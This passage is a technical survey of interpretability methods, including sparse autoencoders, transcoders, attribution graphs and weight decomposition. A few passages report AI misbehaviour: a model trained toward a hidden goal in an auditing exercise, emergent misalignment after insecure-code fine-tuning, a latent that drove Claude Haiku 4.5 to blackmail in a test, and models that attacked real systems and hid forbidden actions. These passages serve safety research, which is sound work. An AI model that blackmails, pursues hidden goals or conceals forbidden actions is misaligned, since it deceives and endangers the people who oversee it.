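The comparison changes when researchers don't know what to look for and so have no labels. Peng and Movva's group argues that this distinction explains most of the conflicting results. SAEs lost in tests where the researcher started with a known concept, and they have done well in applications where the researcher was trying to find one. For example, if a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines, an SAE trained on headlines supplies a long list of candidates, such as economic inequality or direct requests, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. A linear probe can't produce such a list, because someone has to name a concept before training it.

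SAEs are similarly useful for debugging datasets. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set included questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the dense probe's near-perfect score partly depended on a cleanup that SAEs had made possible.

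Kantamneni's team found an even clearer case in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On these sentences, the latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than probes trained on the original labels did.

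Simple methods later found the same problems. Most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that a logistic regression classified as ungrammatical were also mislabeled. In another dataset, an SAE latent revealed that AI-written texts ended in a period more often than human ones. The team reached the same conclusion by running a logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it responded most strongly. SAEs were still more convenient, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the latents. They can also separate several cues at once, whereas a single probe mixes them together.

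Auditing a model for hidden goals is closer to what safety researchers want. In an exercise by Marks and others, one group trained a model to pursue a secret goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind counts the exercise among the successes of SAEs, but Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which means searching the training texts by meaning, also worked well. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can help with an audit, but it doesn't show that they were necessary.

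OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used SAEs to explain why fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared latents before and after fine-tuning and found several that represent misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona controlled the behavior most strongly and could predict which models would show it. Few people would have thought to build a probe for a toxic character, because the training data was about code. But once researchers have found the concept with an SAE, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe for it.

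Marks sees more value in SAEs when researchers know the concept but can't get data that isolates it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, his group started with a gender-biased classifier of professors and nurses, like the one in SAEBench's SCR test. A person read through the latents it used and switched off those related to gender, without needing any examples of female professors or male nurses. Deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, so this task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects SAEs to help where no such shortcut exists, for instance in separating a model's beliefs from its predictions of what a person wants to hear. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since researchers could put the effort they now spend on interpretability into collecting the missing data.

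## Transcoders and attribution graphs

Probing and steering use latents one at a time or in small groups, but many researchers wanted dictionaries that could explain how a model gets from its input to its output. A list of active latents can't do that. Suppose an MLP layer has a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two features. If p is 1 and q is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and removing p changes nothing. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing p reduces the output to 0. SAEs trained before and after the layer might have latents for p, for q and for their combination, but they wouldn't show that p and q together produced the combination. In a real model, an SAE latent's direction usually affects many neurons, so its effect on later latents depends on what else is active.

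### Replacing a layer's computation

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

f = σ(Ex + a)

ŷ = Df + b,

where σ is an activation function such as JumpReLU. Training makes ŷ match y while keeping few latents active. The formulas are almost the same as for an SAE, but the target is now the result of a computation. One latent could read p and q, fire only when both are present, and write whatever the layer writes in that case.

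Connections between latents then become simple. Let d be the decoder direction of a latent in one layer's transcoder, and e the encoder row of a latent in a later layer's transcoder. If the earlier latent fires with strength f, it adds f(e·d) to the later latent's pre-activation through the residual stream, apart from a rescaling step that many models apply before each layer. The weight e·d is the same for every input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) takes the core logic of its method from Jacob Dunefsky and others, who used transcoders in 2024 to trace how latents affect one another.

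Sparsity limits what a transcoder can reproduce. While the same k latents stay active, a small change in the input can change the output only along their k directions, whereas a real MLP layer's output can change along many more. Skip transcoders, which Gemma Scope 2 later included, remove this limit by adding a direct linear path. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared three sizes of each design and found that skip transcoders offered a better tradeoff than SAEs between interpretability and harm to the model's predictions. However, no latent describes what passes through the linear path.

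### Latents that span several layers

Training a separate dictionary for each layer can also be redundant, because ten dictionaries may each learn a latent for a feature that persists through ten layers. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, learn one dictionary for several layers. Those in Gemma Scope 2 are causal, which means each latent writes only to the layer it reads and later ones. An acausal crosscoder reads and reconstructs all of the layers at once. Shi and colleagues report that on an 18-layer model, an acausal crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. But crosscoders of this kind reconstruct activations, so they have the same difficulty as SAEs in explaining computation.

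The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen's team at Anthropic published in March 2025, combines the two ideas. At each layer l, an encoder reads the residual stream xₗ:

fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ).

Latents from that layer and all earlier ones then jointly predict the output of the layer's MLP:

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ.

Here D₁→ₗ is the matrix through which latents at layer 1 write to layer l. A latent has one strength but a different direction for each layer it writes to. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and applies the tanh penalty that Anthropic also used for its SAEs:

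L = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ),

where i runs over all latents and dᵢ is a latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector.

CLTs need a lot of compute because they have many decoders. As in Gemma Scope 2, each pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer needs its own decoder matrix, so the number of matrices grows roughly with the square of the depth. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has MLPs in only 17 layers, which gives 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices, nine times as many as a set of single-layer transcoders needs. For Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million latents would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

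### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Ameisen's team starts by replacing the outputs of all MLP layers with the CLT's predictions, leaving the attention layers unchanged. This produces the replacement model, whose errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

To study a given prompt, the team makes a local replacement model with three changes. It fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens, at their values in the original model. It does the same with the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it. Finally, it adds back the CLT's error at each layer and token, so that the local model's output matches the original model's exactly.

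With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions. This allows the team to draw a graph with four types of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each token, the errors, and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source s to a latent t has the value

Aₛ→ₜ = fₛwₛ→ₜ,

where w adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder row, including routes through attention. Suppose a latent fires with strength 2 and writes to layers 3 and 4, and these two directions have dot products of 0.3 and 0.1 with the encoder row of a latent at layer 5. If there are no other routes, the edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. The incoming edges of a latent add up to its pre-activation, so the graph accounts for why it fired.

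Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter. To find the important ones, the team takes the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if a latent supplies 40% of the input to a second latent, which supplies 50% of the input to the output token, the first latent has an influence of 0.2 on the output through that path. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then removes weak edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. A researcher then reads the examples that activate each latent most, labels the latents, and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes".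 The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the local replacement model. To test it, researchers change a group of latents in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. This test is partly circular because the procedure holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees the direct effects on latents before that layer. The informative results are the indirect effects after that layer and the changes in the model's output.

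### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, using a CLT with 30 million latents. The model correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have done this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

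One path in the graph ran from latents for Dallas through latents for Texas to latents that promote saying "Austin". Another ran from the word "capital" through latents that promote saying the name of a capital to the same "Austin" latents. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a shortcut that doesn't need it.

They tested this by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the group for saying a capital mostly unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

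In a more specific test, the team found latents for California by using a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be unexpected if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The team had to activate the substituted latents more strongly for some places that are not US states, perhaps because those latents fit less naturally into this circuit.

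### How often the method succeeds

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They also wrote that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement model, without error corrections, predicts the same next token as the original. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, matched the original model on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The same CLT used 88 active latents per token and left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest CLT for Haiku used 235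 and left 21.7% unexplained.

These latents share some defects with SAE latents, including splitting. Ameisen's team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" latent that fires on all of them. They found none, and latents became more specific as the CLT grew. Researchers can compensate for this splitting by manually grouping related latents into supernodes.

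### Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders

Ameisen's team compared CLTs with single-layer transcoders using two scores. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from latents and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, measures how much of the influence on the output originates in the prompt's tokens rather than in error nodes. In two example graphs for the same prompt, the CLT and the single-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT had a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37).

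Path length may explain much of that gap. If a fifth of the influence at every step comes from errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. CLTs have shorter paths because one latent can replace several. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next, while the CLT's latents for Copenhagen were all in layer 1. The average path length for an analogy of this kind was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

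CLTs keep some of their advantage when the comparison accounts for the extra resources they need. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some metrics and comparable on others. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published similar joint results on Neuronpedia. On GPT-2, CLTs generally beat single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs performed very similarly in image models, with CLTs equal or slightly ahead when they replaced activations only at the token that summarizes the image. Both did badly when they replaced every layer at every token.

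Attempts to get the same benefit with less compute have had mixed results. The group writing on Neuronpedia expected skip transcoders to help because the linear path carries a latent's output forward, which gives the latent an indirect effect on later layers. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity but generally had lower replacement scores. The group suspects that the path also carries errors forward. Skip transcoders did somewhat better on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, but still not as well as CLTs.

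Another experiment showed that the replacement score is poorly named. The group fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders to preserve the model's predictions when all of them replaced their layers at once. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the replacement model had become a better substitute, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore classes the score as a measure of reconstruction. For replacement, the paper uses KL divergence and how often the two models agree on the most likely token, arguing that a replacement model should be able to explain behavior without error terms.

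The same paper challenges the assumption that transcoders find units the model doesn't already have. Its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". Ameisen's team had found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed a baseline of individual neurons with weak activations removed, but they expected graphs built from raw neurons to yield useful insights too.

### Replications outside Anthropic

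Anthropic did not release its CLTs for Claude, so others had to rebuild the method on open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced Circuit Tracer, a public library developed mainly by participants in Anthropic's fellowship program together with Decode Research. Its first version used single-layer transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope, and later versions added CLTs. EleutherAI released its own library. By August, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

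The replications reproduced many of the original findings, but on small models with less interesting behavior. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested a CLT on GPT-2's circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another, which other researchers had already worked out by hand. Goodfire considered the method validated but saw hints that the CLT decomposed the mechanism differently from earlier work. Such cases are valuable because researchers can compare the graph with an independent account.

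Training a CLT has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100s. The scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ, so the scores don't show that the newer CLTs are better.

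No single training recipe has emerged. A group writing on Neuronpedia got the best results for CLTs with JumpReLU but considered TopK a solid alternative because it needs less tuning. Ameisen's team at Anthropic found that training was significantly worse without shuffling activations across texts, whereas the Neuronpedia group later found that skipping this step made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. Shuffling takes a lot of storage, since a billion tokens' activations from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up over 130 terabytes.

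### Whether the graphs show the model's own mechanism

The method's largest gap is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. The graph takes them as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can complete it with a well-known mechanism that finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph for Haiku shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the new one. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but left out how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

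Graphs include only active latents by default, so they can also miss latents whose inactivity matters. In Haiku, latents for known people suppress the latents that make the model say it can't answer. To explain why the model invents an answer about somebody, a researcher has to ask why those suppressed latents stayed off. Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behavior. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the origin of the refusal.

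A more basic objection is that a CLT may produce the right outputs through different steps from the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. A CLT trained on the network reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Its first-layer latents activated on whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so its graph showed the network's two-step computation as a single step.

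The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose c is 1 and a first-layer latent has strength 1 and a decoder direction of length 1. Its penalty is λ tanh(1) ≈ 0.76λ. If it also writes a direction of length 1 to the second layer, the joined vector has length √2 and the penalty rises by only 0.13λ, to 0.89λ. A separate second-layer latent of the same size would add 0.76λ, about six times as much.

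The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn. Evidence from language models is less direct. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution of single-layer transcoders was spread roughly evenly across the model. The shortcut would cause this pattern, but so would the legitimate merging of duplicate latents. These explanations are hard to separate in the Copenhagen example, where single-layer transcoder latents for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other. The CLT's simpler graph didn't show this reinforcement, so the graph is wrong if the reinforcement occurs in the model itself.

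Single-layer transcoders can also produce the right output without performing the original computation. In a toy example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a transcoder learns to compute absolute values. Two latents per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But if one input with ten nonzero numbers recurs often in the training data, a latent that recognizes this input and writes all ten memorized answers would reduce the number of active latents from ten to one while keeping the output correct.

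Anthropic's own tests partly supported the graphs. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. When Ameisen's team perturbed the original and local replacement models in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement worsened over further layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse, although they reconstructed activations better. Single-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the CLT's higher replacement score did not come with a comparable gain in faithfulness. The graphs are most credible for short chains of effects, especially where an intervention has changed the model's answer as predicted.

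Even a faithful attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show separate latents for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia conclude that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the relationships between representations.

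### Anthropic's work in 2026

Anthropic continued to use dictionaries to examine model behavior. In May 2026, it described a problem with choosing which CLT latent to steer. Two latents both fired on "green" when the model answered a question about the color of grass, and their top examples looked alike. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second latent fed into latents for hexadecimal color codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

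The connections between latents reveal this difference, but the raw weight between two latents can be large even if they never fire together. The team therefore used a weighted version from *Circuit Tracing*:

Vᵢⱼ × (average of fᵢfⱼ)/(average of fⱼ),

where Vᵢⱼ is the fixed weight from latent i to latent j. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar latents and asked it to rank which one would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, descriptions based on top examples alone scored 0.457. Adding the tokens each latent promotes and its strongest downstream connections improved this to 0.355. With only ten groups, the gain is tentative, and most of the problem remains unsolved. The same approach also picked out, from several latents about desperation, the one that could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

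The following month, Anthropic reported that it typically starts an audit with a transcript of worrying behavior, looks for important SAE latents in it, and then uses them as probes on other transcripts or in attribution graphs. An ordinary SAE produces too many activations for this to be convenient. One with an L0 of 50 produces 25,000 activations on a 500-token reply. A project in Anthropic's fellowship program therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, which would leave only 50 activations for the same reply.

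On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the turn-averaged SAE captured what a reply was about better than an ordinary SAE did. When the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the strongest ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was related to incorrect answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged latents to be the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten (74% accuracy versus 95%), because ordinary latents often reveal specific words.

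Meanwhile, other methods were taking over some of the work done by sparse dictionaries. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to translate activations directly into text. The only new item in Anthropic's October update was a technique that needs no dictionary.

The interpretability team had mainly focused on a long-term program of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by decomposing them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey confirmed that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

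Google DeepMind changed course in 2025 after disappointing results with SAEs. Lindsey instead points to growing demand for safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and monitoring its activations becomes more important. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator can use a latent or an attribution graph to study such questions without fully decomposing the model, but has to check that it explains the behavior in question.

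## Decomposing weights instead of activations

A transcoder explains a layer by replacing it with a new network, so the explanation doesn't include the layer's original weights. Since January 2025, a group including Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun has tried to split those weights into parts that each carry out one step of the computation. The three began this work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and later moved to Goodfire.

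### The case against activation dictionaries

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a network's mechanisms produce its activations. A list of directions in the activations doesn't show how the network produced them or how it uses them. The list may also describe the data more than the network, as happened with SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

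Dictionaries also have no natural width. Suppose a layer only applies a linear map, such as a rotation. A transcoder could represent the rotation with 100 latents, each for a common kind of input, or with 10,000 narrower ones. With narrower latents, fewer need to be active at once, so widening the dictionary keeps lowering the loss. If the next layer's dictionary grows as much, the number of possible connections between the two rises from 10,000 to 100 million, although the layer still performs one simple operation.

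A dictionary also doesn't explain how its directions are arranged. An SAE treats its latents as separate units, so it doesn't show why the Albert Einstein latent in the meta-SAE experiment overlaps with the latents for scientists and German. Braun's team suggests that the Einstein direction overlaps with physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything along that direction. If so, the weights would explain why the directions are arranged as they are.

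The team would also define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. This avoids the circular definition that Elhage and colleagues had settled for, but it requires defining "mechanism".

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The team's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. The team expects a single component to hold that fact, and removing it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses it. Training combines three losses:

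- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared error between θ and the sum of all components.
- For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on an input. It adds up the k most important components, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and measures how far the output differs from the original.
- The simplicity loss favors components that span few layers and have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction. The loss adds up |s|^p over the singular values s of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1, as a smooth substitute for counting ranks.

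Braun and colleagues argued that faithfulness prevents splitting, because extra components for the rotation would make the sum differ from the original weights. The group later described a loophole in this argument. A decomposition can use a separate component for every input, which makes it only a lookup table, and still sum to the original weights if a final component cancels the surplus and never counts as active.

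### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition shows what a good decomposition looks like. It computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature, and the columns form a pentagon. The natural components are five matrices Z₁ to Z₅. Each keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else, so they sum to W and each has rank one. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not find them, because it returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

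Suppose the columns have length 1 and every entry of b is −0.31. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the entries of WᵀWx are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. Replacing W with Z₁ gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 before the bias and the same final output, so the network doesn't need the other four columns on this input.

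APD found components whose columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones but were only 89% as long. This resembles the shrinkage in SAEs with an L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues also found training on this model very brittle. Results were better with 40 features in 10 dimensions, where the components reached 94% of the correct length.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

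APD could not scale, because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also depends on k, the number of active components, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, specifying one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full matrix. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into larger components.

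SPD replaces the fixed k with a learned estimate. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output has to stay the same whether an unimportant subcomponent is present, absent or partly present.

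When only feature 1 is present in the pentagon, masking subcomponent 2 by r changes the second entry from 0.31 to 0.31r. The bias cancels this entry for every r, so subcomponent 2's importance can be 0. A mask of 0.5 on subcomponent 1 applies twice because W appears twice in the formula. The first entry falls to 0.25 and the output drops from 0.69 to 0, so subcomponent 1's importance has to be close to 1.

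The full loss is

L = L_faith + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ g^p.

L_faith is the faithfulness loss from APD. L_random measures how much the random masks change the network's output, and L_layer does the same with masks in one layer at a time. The last term pushes importances towards zero. It penalizes how often the network needs a subcomponent, not how large the subcomponent is, so it causes no shrinkage. On the pentagon, SPD recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99% of the correct length. Of its 20 subcomponents, 15 ended up with negligible size.

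SPD also passed a version of the rotation test. When the team inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the toy model, SPD used two subcomponents for it and five for W, although many more were available. APD failed on this model.

Another toy network computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the input weight matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, whereas SPD treated it as a single component of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k, and SPD reproduced the network's computations more closely. But the team had been unsure beforehand how the output matrix should be split, so this part of the experiment could not test either method against a known answer. SPD's results on versions with several layers also varied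 with the random seed.

### From toy models to a small language model

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model built around an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In GPT-2 small, they located subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball."

Random masks proved too weak a test for language models. Two subcomponents might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing either one is not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that decompositions trained only with random masks could produce output worse than chance under the worst choice of masks. Its new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the masks that do the most damage and trains against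 them. This closes the lookup-table loophole, because the search can switch on components that belong to other inputs.

VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. If S is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch, the penalty is roughly

S log₂(1 + S).

The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that the model needs on 1,000 tokens and 8,970 in total for two that it needs on 500 tokens each, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. SPD's importance penalty is the same for both options.

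VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents stayed in use, and an average token needed 205. Keeping only subcomponents with a predicted importance above zero raised the next-token loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. VPD therefore also has a form of reconstruction error, even though its subcomponents nearly sum to the original weights.

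The decomposition is also only partly robust, because masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can destroy the output. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25 after 160 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Under superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise, and most of it averages out. An adversary could remove every unused circuit with negative noise and keep those with positive noise, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. The researchers have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

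### Comparison with transcoders

In the team's first comparison, VPD harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders and CLTs did at every level of sparsity. The comparison was somewhat unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained on each layer separately. The team therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. Some received the original activations at each layer, while others received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the next-token loss rose when each method replaced all four MLP layers.

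| Method | Tested as trained | Tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer outperformed the best transcoders, but its results varied little between tests. The transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which is a good reason to doubt that they reproduce each layer's own computation. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, a language model rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

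One result on splitting is the best support so far for the claim that weights provide a natural stopping point. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

A second test is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. Two parts matched if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. But even between VPD runs that differed only in the random seed, write directions had an average similarity of only 0.48 with their closest counterparts. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match, which would keep the share with several matches low whether or not VPD splits them.

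That low agreement between seeds is itself a problem. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 and CLTs 0.61, although transcoders trained on the final output scored only 0.44. VPD's score drops to 0.28 when the comparison covers whole subcomponents, including both the directions they read and the directions they write. The team replies that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This is possible, but it weakens the hope of finding the network's own mechanisms, a hope that had distinguished this program from dictionary learning.

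### Cost and larger models

VPD takes far more compute to train than a dictionary. Its training run covered about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder. The network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Each training step also runs several rounds of search for harmful masks.

Braun's team argued in 2025 that dictionaries might need as much compute as weight decomposition, since explaining a whole network would require a dictionary for every layer plus the connections between them. The VPD figures don't support this for a small model. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". It also suggests decomposing a model only on the kind of text under study, which could reduce the compute needed.

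A rival group's results suggest that the method needs larger changes. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix in each of three models. ASPD learns a single sparse code that does two jobs. It reconstructs the residual stream, as an SAE does, and it switches rank-one parts of a weight matrix on and off. If g_c is 1 when latent c fires and 0 otherwise, the matrix's output is approximately

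ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c·x) u_c.

Training minimizes the error in this output plus the error in reconstructing the residual stream. It doesn't need to pass a signal through the rest of the model, which makes deep models easier to handle. In the interpretability test, a language model had to pick the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same part. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

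| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder variant | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD did no better or barely better than guessing. Its developers say that three settings usually need extensive tuning on each new model, so a rival's version may understate its performance. Still, the result counts against the claim that VPD is ready for large models, and it shows that VPD, like APD before it, is sensitive to hyperparameters.

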